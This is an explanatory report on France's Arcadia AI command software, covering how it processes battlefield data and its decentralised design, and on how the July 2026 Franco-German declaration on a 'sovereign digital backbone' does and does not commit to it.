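# Arcadia: France's AI Command Software and the Planned Franco-German Digital Backbone

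## What military command software does

Arcadia is command software that the French armed forces are developing to gather battlefield data, analyse it with artificial intelligence (AI) and help headquarters plan operations. It will enter service at the end of 2027 at the earliest (Lausson, *Je pense qu'il faut refuser de dépendre de solutions américaines*, 2026). In July 2026 France and Germany named it in a joint declaration on a "European sovereign digital backbone" for defence. *France and Germany pledge to build a European rival* (Stanciuc, 2026) presents the planned backbone as a rival to the American company Palantir.

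Palantir sells software that combines and analyses large stores of data, and its customers include armed forces and intelligence services. The US armed forces use its command software, Maven Smart System, and NATO uses a separate version. The system grew out of Project Maven, which C4ISRNet (2026) describes as a Pentagon programme that uses AI to detect and track objects in drone and surveillance data. Gen. Patrick Justel, deputy chief of the French Army staff, called Arcadia "our response to Maven" at a briefing covered in *France to test its own AI-powered battlefield command in June NATO exercise* (Ruitenberg, 2026).

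Both products serve command and control, or C2, the work of directing forces. NATO doctrine defines it as the authority that one designated person exercises over forces to accomplish a mission. French doctrine treats control as the part of command in which the commander, having analysed the situation, planned and given orders, directs their execution and judges the results. *Intelligence Artificielle pour les centres de commandements et contrôle*, a paper by Besson, Chenebeau and colleagues from the French defence company Thales, cites both definitions and then uses "C2" for the software itself, as many people in the field do. Thales sells such software and, according to La Lettre's *Thales CEO Patrice Caine goes all-in to win billions* (2026), plans to bid on every layer of Arcadia, so its paper is better evidence of how command software works than of how well it performs.

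### From a drone image to an order

When a French drone films a vehicle at the edge of a wood, the image first has to reach a headquarters over radio links that may be slow or that the enemy may jam. AI can already help at this stage by reducing the amount of data sent. On a small computer of the kind that fits in a vehicle, Thales engineers ran a program that labels each region of an image as car, person, building and so on. Sending the labels instead of the picture cut the volume of data by a factor of 100. A version that discarded less kept the original pixels of the cars and compressed the rest heavily. Both methods discard detail according to the program's labels, so if it labels a camouflaged launcher as vegetation, the headquarters receives only that label or a blurred image.

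The next step is identification. Developers train a recognition program on images that human experts have labelled, adjusting it until its labels match theirs. The program then gives each new image a label and a probability, such as "tank, 80%". The Ministère des Armées, the French armed forces ministry, has a tool called TAIIA that detects objects in the large volume of images from satellites. Military recognition is harder than civilian recognition because examples are scarce. Many images are secret, and some equipment exists only in small numbers. Developers fill the gap partly with simulated images. Opponents also try to deceive the program. Besson and colleagues describe how an army can protect its valuable units by feeding the enemy's AI false targets, such as realistic inflatable vehicles, heat simulators and radio emitters, and an enemy can do the same to France.

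Seconds later a radar reports a moving object near the same wood. Data fusion combines such reports into one estimate, first by matching those that concern the same object and then by merging their measurements. The reports come in different formats, with gaps, and with errors of time and position that the sensor may or may not state. The usual way to merge two positions is to weight each by its precision. If the drone places the vehicle 1,000 metres along a road with a typical error of 20 metres, and the radar places it at 1,060 metres with a typical error of 40, the weights are 1/20² and 1/40², or four to one. The merged estimate is 1,012 metres, with a typical error of about 18 metres, smaller than either sensor's. A Kalman filter, a method that Thales uses, repeats this calculation over time. It projects the vehicle's position forward from its last known movement, then corrects the projection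 with each new measurement. The merged estimate is misleading if the two reports concerned different vehicles, so operators need to be able to merge two tracks, or split one, by hand.

The vehicle now appears as a symbol on a map. When several headquarters work from the same current map of friendly and enemy forces, they have a common operational picture. French officers call the tactical version the SITAC, for *situation tactique*. If communications fail, each headquarters is left with its own copy, which goes out of date. A map can also show too many symbols to read easily. In the Thales example, software detected individual tanks and grouped them into three platoons, so an officer had three symbols to read instead of one for every tank. The software kept following the platoons after the sensors had lost them.

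The staff, the officers who prepare a commander's decisions, must then judge what those platoons are doing. French Army staffs follow a set method for this, called MEDOT, which goes from analysing the situation to writing orders. Thales's software proposes answers to some of the method's questions, drawing on a stored model of the context and of enemy doctrine. It uses Bayesian reasoning, giving each possible enemy plan a starting probability and revising it as observations come in.

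Judging the enemy's intent is probably the most fragile step, because it depends on the enemy behaving roughly as the stored model predicts, and any earlier mistake carries over into it. If recognition, fusion and grouping were each right 90% of the time, and their errors were independent, all three would be right only about 73% of the time. More sensors looking at the same wood would improve those odds, though a good decoy that fooled several of them at once would reduce them.

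Once the staff has a view of the enemy, it prepares options. Some of the software for this is quite ordinary, such as a Thales program that colours each point of a map by how easily a given type of unit can cross it. The program uses tables of rules, such as that cavalry needs roads of a certain width and that forest suits infantry. Decision support, in the narrower sense, is software that helps people choose between options when none is best on every count. Besson and colleagues take the case of drones that must go and identify several possible threats. Sending many of them shortens the mission but leaves fewer for a more urgent threat that may appear later. Choosing between holding two drones back and finishing 30 minutes sooner is a matter of preference that data can't settle. With their tool, MYRIAD, experts state which trade-offs they find acceptable. The tool builds a scoring model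 from the answers and shows how much each criterion contributed to an option's score. Planners used it for drones in a 2024 exercise called REPMUS.

Large language models can help with staff work, much of which is reading and writing. A large language model is a program that has learned from a large amount of text by guessing missing words, and it can summarise documents, answer questions and write drafts. The French Army has its own model for staff officers, Berthier, named after Napoleon's chief of staff. In a command system, an officer might type a request to be warned if enemy units start to manoeuvre. An AI agent (a program that carries out a task in several steps) would then search the incoming reports and send alerts. Software can also draft the short order that amends an existing plan, or draw the plan over a map. Because a fluent draft may still be wrong, Thales's engineers want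 the models to list the sources behind each result and attach a reliable confidence score.

The commander then decides and sends orders through the same system. Units report back, the drone observes the wood again, and the system updates the picture. Thales describes AI throughout as an assistant that leaves the military hierarchy intact, which is formally true. But a commander with two minutes to approve a recommendation can check very little of the recognition, fusion and inference behind it, and shortening decision time is one of the main reasons for buying the software. C4ISRNet has already reported questions about speed, accountability and harm to civilians after AI-assisted targeting in Iran.

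Armies accept the risk because they see no workable alternative. Besson and colleagues argue that hiring more analysts to go through the images and reports would fail even with unlimited staff, because the analysts would spend their time talking to each other to reach a common view. This is a vendor's argument, but it seems right for large volumes of sensor data. It is less obviously right for judging intent, where the volume is small and disagreement between analysts may be useful.

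### Command systems, analysis tools and weapons

Ifri (2026), a French foreign-policy institute, lists many military uses of AI besides command, including reconnaissance, target identification, logistics, cyber defence, electronic warfare, training, military medicine and weapon autonomy. Three kinds of product matter for the debate over Arcadia, and people often confuse them.

Command systems such as Arcadia and the Maven Smart System support a staff in planning, preparing, directing and assessing an operation, and they typically produce orders. Intelligence-analysis tools produce assessments by helping analysts find connections between people, places, messages and events. Palantir sells both kinds, Maven for command and Gotham for intelligence analysis. In an amendment before the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, deputies of the left-wing group LFI wrote that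 France depends on Palantir through Maven inside NATO and through Gotham at the DGSI, its domestic intelligence service. The amendment is a partisan text that calls for a sovereign replacement, but its distinction between the two systems holds, and it means that replacing Maven with a French command system would not automatically replace Gotham.

The software inside a weapon steers a missile or aims a gun. It must respond within a guaranteed time, often a very short one, whereas a command system may or may not face such a limit, depending on the level of headquarters it serves. Besson and colleagues state that command systems remain "distinct" from weapon systems. But a command system can pass a target's position to the unit or weapon that will strike it, and the distinction becomes less sharp as the pace of combat rises. Besson and colleagues describe defence against small piloted attack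 drones as a new use for AI in command systems, one that works only if the path from sensor through command software to weapon is short enough. In such a defence, staff assessment and the weighing of options largely disappear, and a person either approves the action or has set a rule beforehand.

### Why armies want one data layer

The drone image passed through perhaps half a dozen programs on its way to the commander. In most armed forces, such programs come from different suppliers and different decades, and each stores its data in its own way. Two programs need a gateway to exchange data. This is software that translates the messages of one into the format of the other, and engineers must update it whenever either program changes. Connecting *n* programs directly to one another takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 gateways, or 45 for ten programs and 190 for twenty. If all the programs instead read from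 and write to one shared data layer in an agreed format, each needs only one connection.

A shared layer also lets people use data for purposes that its first owner never considered. An Army text in the French Navy's magazine Cols bleus (2025) gives the example of a single operating reading from a piece of equipment. A maintenance team can treat the reading as a warning that a part is about to fail. To a cyber defence team, it may be an early sign of an attack, and an intelligence officer can combine it with other data to understand what is happening in a battle. If the reading stays inside the maintenance application, only the maintenance team benefits.

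The idea is older than the current wave of AI. In an April 2019 speech, reprinted by the Ministère des Armées, then minister Florence Parly asked her services to open up their separate stores of data and share them. She called this a matter of culture as well as procedure, and asked the defence industry not to cling to ownership of data. The armed forces are still working on it seven years later, which suggests that the obstacles were not only technical.

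A shared layer has drawbacks. An intruder can find more in one place, so each item of data needs its own rules about who may open it and in what circumstances. Whoever runs the layer also gains power over everything that depends on it. The chief of the French defence staff had this in mind in October 2026 when, as Boursorama's *IA de défense* (2026) reported, he called control of data central to sovereignty and ruled out relying on China or the United States for it.

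### The French bodies involved

This report refers often to five French organisations, including the general staff and the Army staff. The general staff (*état-major des armées*) works for the chief of the defence staff and covers all the services. It has one deputy chief for operations and another for plans, and Arcadia is to be its command platform. The Army staff runs and prepares only the land forces, and Army units have tested Arcadia in exercises. The Army staff needs command software urgently because it has a deadline to meet. Theatrum Belli, a French military affairs site, reported in June 2026 that the new Army chief of staff, Jacques Langlade de Montgros, inherits the goal of being able to deploy a modernised division of 15,000 to 20,000 soldiers within 30 days by 2027.

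The DGA (*direction générale de l'armement*), the procurement agency, turns military needs into programmes and contracts. In May 2026, for example, it ordered 16 radar vehicles for the Army from the Swedish companies Saab and Scania. AMIAD, the ministry's agency for defence AI, was created in May 2024. It coordinates the ministry's AI projects and also builds AI tools and puts them into service, according to AASSDN, an association of former members of the French defence intelligence services. AMIAD plans to make 300 hires by the end of 2026.

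The newest of the five is the digital commission, the *Commissariat au numérique de défense* or CND, which began work on 1 September 2025 directly under the minister. It took over three older bodies: one for digital policy, one for military networks, and one within the DGA for digital projects. The Ministère des Armées' *Réforme du numérique au ministère* (2025) lists its tasks as supporting operations, helping to build the future combat system around data, and keeping the ministry's everyday computing running. Its purchases come to about €1.3 billion a year, according to La Lettre's *Les entreprises du Cercle de l'arbalète se positionnent sur les marchés* (2026). The ministry also announced that AMIAD would join the commission during 2026, which would put the state's AI developers and its military networks under one head.

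## What the July 2026 declaration says about Arcadia

President Emmanuel Macron and Chancellor Friedrich Merz chaired the Franco-German Defence and Security Council on 17 July 2026 at Nörvenich, a German air base. Weeks earlier, France and Germany had scrapped the Future Combat Air System (FCAS), their joint fighter project, after Airbus and Dassault failed to agree. According to Reuters' *Franco-German defence cooperation under strain as Macron, Merz meet* (2026), the two governments wanted to show they could still work together on defence. In *Franco-German deterrence exercises and defence cooperation planning*, OSW, a Warsaw think tank, likewise describes the broad agenda as an attempt to ease the tension over FCAS. Governments in that position have good reason to list every joint project they can, even ones they have barely discussed.

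The German federal government (Bundesregierung) published the meeting's conclusions in English as *Conclusion of the Franco-German Defence and Security Council* (2026). It labelled the German version, *Schlussfolgerungen des Deutsch-Französischen Verteidigungs- und Sicherheitsrats* (2026), a courtesy translation, so the English wording should probably prevail where the two differ. Arcadia appears only in item (h), the last of the eight lettered items in the part on defence cooperation.

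### The wording of item (h)

In item (h), a single sentence, the two countries "will examine the development of a European sovereign digital backbone", with the stated aim of data sovereignty. They will take into account French and German products in data-centric security, AI and cloud computing, such as "the French ARCADIA solution as well as comparable German solutions".

"Examine" is one of the weaker verbs in the list. For combat aircraft, the governments "will define" a standard and "develop" a framework to go with it. For missile early warning, they will "continue the implementation" of an existing initiative. On missile defence they will only "explore" cooperation, and on long-range missiles they will "assess" opportunities. The German version uses *prüfen* (to check or examine) for tanks, long-range missiles, space and the backbone alike, so the difference between "examine" and "assess"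 probably means little. Both are clearly weaker than "define", in German as well as English. The two countries will examine "the development" of a backbone (*Aufbau*, building up, in German), which leaves open whether they will develop one at all.

The phrase "taking into consideration" obliges the two governments to look at certain products but not to choose any. The declaration also leaves unclear what kind of product Arcadia is an example of. In English, "solutions" can apply to all three terms before it: data-centric security (which protects each item of data with its own access rules instead of relying on a guarded network), AI, and cloud. The German text uses the compound *Cloud-Lösungen*, cloud solutions, so on a strict reading Arcadia is an example of a cloud product, which is odd for command software. This may just be loose translation, but officials who had settled Arcadia's role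 in the backbone would probably have written a clearer sentence.

The declaration mentions Arcadia only as an example, after "e.g." (*beispielsweise* in German), so removing it would not change either country's obligation. The governments do not name the "comparable German solutions" or define what would make a product comparable. The phrase gives an equal place to Germany, which was working on its own data platform. Still, Arcadia is the only product named in item (h), and the German chancellor agreed to that text at least 17 months before the software enters service. This helps the French government, which wants to offer Arcadia to allies.

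The declaration doesn't define "sovereign" either. Four weeks earlier, the French and German governments had published a definition for civil use in their *Franco-German Joint Paper on Digital Sovereignty* (2026). According to Germany's digital ministry (BMDS), its officials drafted the paper with officials from the chancellery and the French directorate for enterprises, mainly for the European Commission and EU member states. The two countries' cabinets also met on 17 July, and the Bundesregierung's *Conclusion of the 26. Franco-German Ministerial Council* (2026) summarises the definition as strengthening Europe's capacity to act independently while keeping markets open and cooperating with trusted partners. A disclaimer at the top of the joint paper excludes defence and national security, so the definition does not apply to item (h). If it did, a sovereign backbone could perhaps include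 some American components.

### What item (h) leaves out

Item (h) contains no budget, deadline or lead company. These omissions matter more because other parts of the declaration are quite specific. The two governments say their joint air transport squadron will be fully operational by the end of 2026. For long-range missiles, they give a range of 2,500 kilometres and name ArianeGroup as a company whose capabilities they will examine. The declaration doesn't include the expected service date for Arcadia that Lausson reports, which is the end of 2027 at the earliest. Naming a lead company would have been hard even for the French part, since in October La Lettre was still describing Thales and lower-profile rivals as competing for the Arcadia contracts.

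The conclusions do not mention Palantir or Maven. The closest they come is in the part about NATO, where the governments state a general aim to reduce their "strategic dependencies". Item (h) does not commit the governments to stop using any American system, or explain how a European backbone would work alongside the one NATO already has.

The conclusions are a political statement, with no ratification procedure or date of entry into force. They cite the 2019 Treaty of Aachen only as the basis of the two countries' ambitions. OSW finds few commitments in them that a future French president could not withdraw from. France elects a president in 2027, and the nationalist National Rally opposes joint defence initiatives. The legal form hardly matters for item (h), because even a ratified treaty with the same wording would oblige the two governments only to look into a backbone. They could do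 that and still decide against it.

### What "digital backbone" might mean

Arcadia's inclusion in item (h) counts against reading "backbone" as network engineers use it, for the main links that carry traffic between the other parts of a network. A backbone of that kind moves data without analysing it, so Arcadia would have little to contribute. The ministerial council did use the word in roughly this sense on the same day, when it called IRIS², the EU's planned constellation of communications satellites, the "data backbone" of a European space system.

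The components in item (h) better fit a shared data layer with built-in security rules and AI services. Arcadia could then run on that layer as one application alongside a German one, or France could contribute parts of Arcadia to the layer itself.

The German defence ministry (BMVg) describes a narrower project. Its press release of 17 July, *Deutsch-Französischer Verteidigungs- und Sicherheitsrat stärkt strategische Zusammenarbeit von Deutschland und Frankreich* (2026), says the two countries are examining an AI-supported European data analysis platform to fuse information from systems such as drones, satellites and radars. In September, TNW's *Berlin fears France’s Palantir rival is a new dependency, Politico reports* (2026) added signals intelligence to the list and described the product as a single operational picture for commanders, which is close to what a command system provides.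 On this reading, Arcadia and any German equivalent would compete for the same role, and it would be much harder to avoid choosing between them.

The BMVg description is the best official evidence of what the backbone would do, because it comes from one of the two defence ministries on the day of the agreement. But it gives only the German view, and the press release does not name Arcadia. The two meanings are partly compatible, because a platform that fuses data from many sources needs a shared layer underneath. However, a study of the layer would involve different costs and suppliers from a study of the platform, and item (h) does not specify which study the governments will carry out.

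### Other digital projects in the same text

Three other items in the conclusions also concern military data and networks, which makes them easy to confuse with the backbone.

| Item | Subject | Agreed step |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Collaborative combat standard | Data exchange between European fighters and the drones that fly with them | Define the standard and develop a secure framework |
| (c) Main Ground Combat System (MGCS) | Networked combat between crewed and uncrewed tracked vehicles | Research, up to a proof of concept |
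| (g) JEWEL | Early warning of missile attack | Continue the work and admit further partners |
| (h) Digital backbone | Undefined; data-centric security, AI and cloud | Examine its development |

The aircraft standard, item (a), is the one most easily confused with the backbone, because the governments want it to provide "sovereign, interoperable and scalable information sharing". Because FCAS ended without a joint fighter, the two countries want their separate aircraft to be able to exchange data in flight. The commitment to this standard is firmer than the one to the backbone, because it includes an open, modular architecture and shared interfaces, the technical agreements that let one country's equipment read another's data. Item (h), on the backbone, includes neither, although a backbone serving several countries would need shared interfaces at least as much.

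MGCS began as a plan for a joint tank to replace the German Leopard 2 and the French Leclerc. OSW expects the two countries to abandon the common vehicle and work on eight areas of technology, including sensors, guns and protection, that each could use in its own tanks. The research in item (c) covers autonomous driving and data exchange between vehicles that fight together, whereas Arcadia serves a headquarters staff.

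The Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine's *Results of the Franco-German Summit* (2026) describes the purpose of JEWEL (Joint Early Warning for a European Lookout) as warning of ballistic and hypersonic threats. JEWEL has a command-and-control part as well as sensors in space and on the surface, so France and Germany are already working together on one command system. That system has a single task, however, and the governments do not mention Arcadia in connection with it.

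Data from all three projects could eventually feed a common backbone, but the conclusions contain no plan for this. If different officials define the aircraft standard, the tank links and the backbone separately, someone will have to build gateways between them later.

### How the press reported it

Stanciuc's report opened by saying that France and Germany had "pledged" to develop a European alternative to Palantir's military software. It called Arcadia "the model" and "the starting point", and described the declaration as signed. But the report's second sentence correctly said that the two countries had committed to "examine" a backbone.

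The text supports that second sentence. Item (h) contains only a pledge to examine something, and it mentions Arcadia after an "e.g.", which does not justify the priority implied by "starting point". "Model" is slightly better supported, because the word "comparable" makes Arcadia the product that the German ones are measured against, but that is weak evidence that the two countries will copy it. The published conclusions name no signatories, whereas the ministerial council's conclusions record signatures that day on a declaration about fusion energy and a position paper on quantum technology.

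The press version is a reasonable guess about motives. A platform that fuses data from drones, satellites and radars would do part of Maven's work, and Stanciuc notes that the domestic intelligence services of both countries had already chosen a French company, ChapsVision, over Palantir. Some officials in Paris, and perhaps in Berlin, may well want the rival described in the headline. The label "European" was also already in use before the summit. In June, Euronews's *NATO drills* (Rommen, 2026) called Arcadia a "European response to Maven", although France was developing it with French firms. The two governments were more careful and called it "the French ARCADIA solution".

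*Working together to build a secure Europe* (Bundesregierung, 2026), the German government's summary of the leaders' press conference, does not include Arcadia or the backbone among its main points. It lists integrated air defence, stand-off weapons, the tank maker KNDS and German participation in a French nuclear exercise. OSW's analysis of the summit does not mention Arcadia. These omissions are weak evidence, but a government that had just decided to build a replacement for Palantir's battlefield software would probably have announced it.

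By September, TNW, which had published Stanciuc's article, was writing that the two leaders had agreed "to explore" a backbone. It called the reference to German solutions "diplomacy rather than a decision" and reported signs of German wariness about Arcadia. This later account is much closer to the declaration's text than Stanciuc's article is.

### Whether the new armament dialogue gives the backbone an owner

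Directly after item (h), the governments announce a regular dialogue between Germany's state secretary for armament and innovation and the *délégué général pour l'armement*, who heads the French procurement agency, the DGA. The two countries will take turns hosting the meetings. OSW describes the consultations as annual, but the conclusions do not set an interval. The officials will discuss all relevant questions of joint armament and defence innovation within the Franco-German Armament and Innovation Committee.

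The backbone falls within that remit, so the two countries can discuss it in the dialogue. A body responsible for the backbone would also need a mandate to define it, money to study it and a date to report back, but the conclusions provide none of these. The two countries did assign responsibility for nuclear deterrence by creating a Nuclear Steering Group, which the president and the chancellor chair jointly, with their foreign and defence ministries taking part.

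The head of the DGA, who holds the French seat in the dialogue, may need the agreement of the general staff and the digital commission before offering Germany anything on Arcadia. The software is meant for the general staff, and the commission has taken over the DGA's body for digital projects. The dialogue could still become important if the two officials put the backbone on their agenda and commission a study with a deadline, because item (h) contains no other procedure for the examination.

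## Data-centric command: what Arcadia does and how it is built

Item (h) lists data-centric security first among its technologies, and French officers also want headquarters to work in a data-centric way. Gen. Benoît Desmeulles of the French 1st Army Corps has called data the ammunition of the command post. According to Developments Today's *France wants its own AI backbone for combat data*, which rewrites an April 2026 Defense News report, he announced a French equivalent of Project Maven that would let dispersed staffs work on shared data with the help of advanced AI. The article doesn't name Arcadia, though the description fits it. Desmeulles said the corps was already getting very good results from data-centric work, which is encouraging, though he is a commander assessing a project he supports.

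In data-centric command, a staff's data exists independently of the programs that produce and display it. Each record includes a description of what the object is, who observed it and when, how precise the position is, and who may read it, so any authorised program can use the record.

In the older arrangement, each application keeps its own data. Suppose an intelligence program stores a drone's detection as "tank, 80%", while the artillery has a separate target list with a field for position but none for probability. When an officer retypes the detection into the artillery list, or a gateway translates it, the 80% is lost. If the drone's operators later correct "tank" to "tractor", the artillery list still shows a tank. In a data-centric system, both programs read the same record, so the correction reaches both.

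The difficult part is agreeing on what the data means. One program may count a company's strength as the soldiers on its books, and another as those fit to fight that morning. Engineers use the word "ontology" for an agreed list of the things data can describe and the relations between them. In *Le combat en réseau data-centré*, an essay published by Theatrum Belli, Hubert Legrand argues that the Army needs ontology specialists and that its culture is rather behind. Legrand is a retired general who now runs government relations for a division of Thales. The company wants to sell such systems, but his admission about the Army does little to help it do so.

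When data is shared, a false detection that once misled one cell of a headquarters can mislead all of them within seconds. Each record therefore needs a history that lets staff find and withdraw anything based on that record.

The French Army also wants Arcadia to be decentralised, which is different from being data-centric. A system could keep labelled, shareable data in a single data centre near Paris, or spread its data across a dozen servers in the field in files that only one program can open.

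### From sensors to command posts

UNDEF's *Francia pondrá a prueba su propio sistema de mando*, an Argentine reprint of the C4ISRNet report on Gen. Justel's June 2026 briefing, briefly but clearly describes how the Army intends to build Arcadia. Justel was speaking for the land forces, but Lausson noted after the press presentation of 29 September 2026 that Arcadia is for all the services. The design Justel explained in terms of Army command posts will therefore have to suit ships and air bases too, and Legrand warns that the services have very different command cultures.

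The lowest layer is the data sources. Justel did not list them in the reported briefing. Thales (2026) writes that command systems in general connect to cameras, radars, weather stations and weapons, and Arcadia could hardly work without most of these. Existing military software is probably just as important a source. In Theatrum Belli, Legrand wants a network of data hubs to link commanders' information systems with those of specialist branches. Arcadia also builds on Artemis, a ministry project that began in 2022 and uses AI to process very large amounts of defence data.

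The volume of data explains much of the rest of the design. Boursorama's article on Arcadia describes future wars in which armed forces process millions of data items a minute. If each item were only one kilobyte, a million a minute would require about 133 megabits per second, far more than most battlefield radios carry. Units in the field therefore cannot realistically send everything to a distant data centre, even without enemy jamming.

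Arcadia puts servers near the fighting, and all command posts are to connect to them. Justel said the Army already has a network of data hubs and is buying more. A hub would normally store incoming records, check who may read them, answer queries from nearby posts and send copies to other hubs. Its size can vary, since Thales notes that command software runs on anything from a data centre to an armoured vehicle's computer. Smaller hubs are easier to hide and move, but they have less computing power for AI. Legrand lists low bandwidth and electricity use among the Army's technical needs, because fuel for generators has to be brought to the front.

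Legrand suggests that two levels of command share the management of the hubs in the Army's future organisation. The army corps would look after data for the whole network, and the division, which conducts the battle, would direct digital operations. The Army may divide the work differently.

The posts and servers form a mesh, in which each connects to several others, so traffic can go round a broken link. In a network with a single centre, a post that loses its link to the centre loses contact with the rest of the network. Suppose that each radio link fails 20% of the time, independently of the others. Two posts with only a direct link lose contact 20% of the time. If they also have a second route through a third post, which needs two working links and so fails 36% of the time, they lose contact only 0.2 × 0.36, or about 7%, of the time. Airbus (2026), one of the companies that Justel named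 as partners, expects armies to move from centralised command posts to distributed ones in order to survive.

The improvement is smaller if a jammer blocks a whole area, because all the links there fail together. Relaying traffic also means more transmissions, which an enemy can use to locate the transmitters. This is why Legrand wants forces to switch between many kinds of connection, from high-frequency radio to satellites and civilian-style 5G, and to hide among ordinary signals.

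The AI programs and the tools that officers see on their screens sit above the network. Berthier, the Army's language model, is the only AI component that Justel described by name. Aliyeva's *France is testing non-US AI for military planning*, on the Azerbaijani site AzerNEWS, lists broader functions for Arcadia, including real-time analysis of battlefield data, recommendations for operations and communication between levels of command. These are plausible for a command system, but the article cites no source for the list beyond Justel, and the longer report of his briefing does not contain it. The Army was still developing uses for Arcadia in June, internally and with companies, so any list of tools may soon be out of date.

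The reported briefing also leaves out the number of hubs, how many copies of each record they keep, the links between them and the rules for access. When asked about the system he had announced, Desmeulles declined to give technical specifics. There is good reason to keep some of these details secret, since knowing the number of servers would help an enemy target them. La Lettre's *Thales* (2026) reported that firms were still competing for the Arcadia contracts in October, so other details may not have been decided yet.

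### What decentralisation gains

Justel said Arcadia spreads its data because this preserves "the autonomy of what remains" after the loss of a server or connection, and because a decentralised system is easier to set up. The second reason is only partly convincing. The Army can add hubs one at a time without waiting for a large central cloud, but keeping many servers synchronised is harder than running one.

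The first reason is stronger, and an example with invented numbers gives an idea of its size. Suppose each server has a probability of 0.2 of failing permanently during an operation, independently of the others. Data held on three servers is lost only if all three fail, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008. Out of 1,000 records, the staff would lose an average of 200 if each were held on one server and 8 if each were held on three.

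The weak assumption is that the servers fail independently. A fire could destroy three servers in the same barn, and a shared software flaw could make all three fail at once. If such a common event has a probability of 0.05, and each server's overall probability of failure stays at 0.2, the probability of losing all three copies is about 0.054, almost seven times the earlier figure. A fourth server exposed to the same event would only reduce this to about 0.051. After the first few copies, the Army would therefore gain more from separating its servers and varying their software than from buying more of the same kind.

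Copies also make it more likely that the enemy will capture some of the data. If each server has a 5% chance of being captured, again independently, the chance that the enemy captures at least one of three is about 14%. Encryption reduces the damage, and so does the data-centric security that Legrand recommends. He combines it with "zero trust", which means checking every request for data, even from inside the network. The enemy should learn little from a server captured in such a system, unless the keys were captured with it.

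### Keeping the copies in agreement

The larger cost appears when posts lose contact with each other and their copies begin to differ.

If two brigade command posts lose contact at 14:00 and a patrol tells the first at 14:05 that a bridge is down, the second post's map will still show the bridge as intact, and the post could send a convoy towards it. After 20 minutes without updates, an enemy column moving at 30 km/h can also be up to 10 kilometres from where the map shows it. Showing the age of each symbol would help, though officers under pressure may not look.

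The designers of such a system have to choose what happens to new entries during the break. If they put consistency first, everyone who gets an answer gets the same, current one, but a post must refuse any change it cannot confirm with the others. If they put availability first, every working post keeps accepting reports and answering questions, but some of the answers will be wrong. Eric Brewer, an American computer scientist, conjectured in 2000 that no system spread over several machines can guarantee both while the network is split, and Seth Gilbert and Nancy Lynch proved it two years later. Better engineering can make splits rarer and shorter, but designers still have to choose how the system behaves during one.

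One common way to preserve consistency is to accept a change only when a majority of the servers confirm it. In the three-server example, where each server fails with probability 0.2, two or more fail with probability 0.104, so the post would be unable to record anything new about 10% of the time. If one working server is enough to accept a change, that falls to 0.8%, but servers that cannot reach each other may then accept contradictory changes.

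Justel's phrase about the autonomy of what remains suggests that Arcadia puts availability first, at least for most data. That is the natural choice for an army, because a post in battle needs to log sightings even when it cannot reach a second server. The difficulty comes when the connection returns and the software has to reconcile what each post recorded.

Sightings are fairly easy to reconcile, because the system can keep both posts' reports and merge them as it would do with reports from two sensors. The current state of a bridge is harder to reconcile. A rule that keeps the newest entry fails if one server's clock is off, or if somebody entered at 14:10 what a drone had filmed at 13:50. Orders are the hardest, because if both posts have sent the same reserve company to different villages, no software can merge the two orders afterwards, and the company may already have left.

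A common remedy is to give one post the sole right to change certain records. For example, only the division could commit the reserve. If the brigades lost contact with it, they would wait, or a named deputy would take over after a set time. Choosing such a rule is a command decision as well as a software one. Legrand wants Army doctrine to cover work in "degraded mode", when systems only partly function. He asks for general principles early because doctrine that waits for the equipment will always be late. Justel did not explain in the reported briefing how Arcadia will reconcile its copies. The Army could test this in exercises like those it has already held, by cutting posts off for several hours and measuring how long their records take to match again.

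### Whether Arcadia is built on Berthier

The longer report of the briefing says that Arcadia builds on Artemis and mentions no other foundation. It introduces Berthier as part of the Army's wider work on AI for command and control, so it does not support Aliyeva's statement that Arcadia "is built on" Berthier. The statement is also doubtful on technical grounds, because a language model such as Berthier can search and summarise the data in a hub but does not perform the functions that make Arcadia a command system. Those functions are copying records between servers, controlling access to them and keeping a map up to date, and the software could still do useful work with them if Berthier were removed.

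Berthier is therefore probably one tool that Arcadia uses or will use, although the report does not state outright that the model runs inside it. The armed forces also have access to other language models. *« Un véritable changement de paradigme »* (Thierry, 2026), an article on AMIAD's work, reports that the ministry's partnership with the French developer Mistral AI covers drafting arms contracts and planning naval missions. Mistral is also one of the companies working on Arcadia.

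Justel named three tasks for Berthier. It synthesises information, retrieves operational data and helps officers draft proposed courses of action.

Synthesis means turning, for example, forty overnight reports into one page for the morning briefing. The danger is that the page leaves out something important, because an officer who reads only the summary has no way of noticing the omission.

Retrieval answers a specific question, such as which bridges in the sector can carry a 60-tonne tank. In the usual design, a search program finds the relevant records and passes them to the language model, which writes an answer from them. This works better than relying on what the model learned in training, which cannot include this morning's damage. But the answer is only as current as the data at the nearest hub. A post that has been cut off for three hours will get an answer based on data that is three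 hours old, with no sign of its age unless the system includes the date and time of each record.

A course of action is an outline plan that sets out which unit goes where, in what order and for what purpose. Staffs usually prepare several and compare them. Berthier can produce first drafts quickly, so a staff can consider more options, including some that a tired officer would not have thought of. Someone still has to check each draft against facts such as fuel stocks, which takes up part of the time saved.

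The model's location also matters, because if Berthier runs only in a data centre in France, a post that loses its long-distance link keeps its data but loses the assistant that searches it. Running the model on field hubs would avoid this but require more hardware and power there. A model with 20 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, needs about 40 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per parameter. A server can hold that much, but it is too much for most radio operators' laptops. Justel's reported remarks do not include Berthier's size or where it runs, so it is quite possible that Arcadia's data is decentralised but its AI is not.

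### Whether Arcadia picks targets

The public accounts of Arcadia do not answer this question. Part of the confusion comes from treating several steps as one: recognising an object as a tank, proposing it as a target, and approving the strike.

There is no solid evidence that Arcadia itself recognises or proposes targets. The report of Justel's briefing says that Maven helps commanders identify targets, but it attributes no such function to Arcadia and does not include targeting among the tasks it lists for Berthier. Aliyeva includes targeting among the decisions that Arcadia supports, but provides no quotation or official document to back this up. Euronews (2026) mentions target identification only as a general function of AI battlefield systems.

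Even so, Arcadia will probably support targeting in some form when it enters service, given that the Army calls it its response to Maven. Legrand observes that in Ukraine the sequence from intelligence to targeting to firing now takes a few minutes at most, and an army that wants to match this needs its command system to carry target data. Arcadia could do so without its own recognition program, by displaying what other software has detected. A course of action also normally covers what to strike, so a draft from Berthier could include proposed targets even if nobody had designed the model to produce them. Before Arcadia enters service, the French government should say how far it will go in proposing targets and what checks will apply.

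AMIAD evidently considers the issue unresolved. In Thierry's article, the agency explains how it handles the tension between using AI to conduct operations and guaranteeing respect for humanitarian law, which requires attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians.

### What commanders still decide

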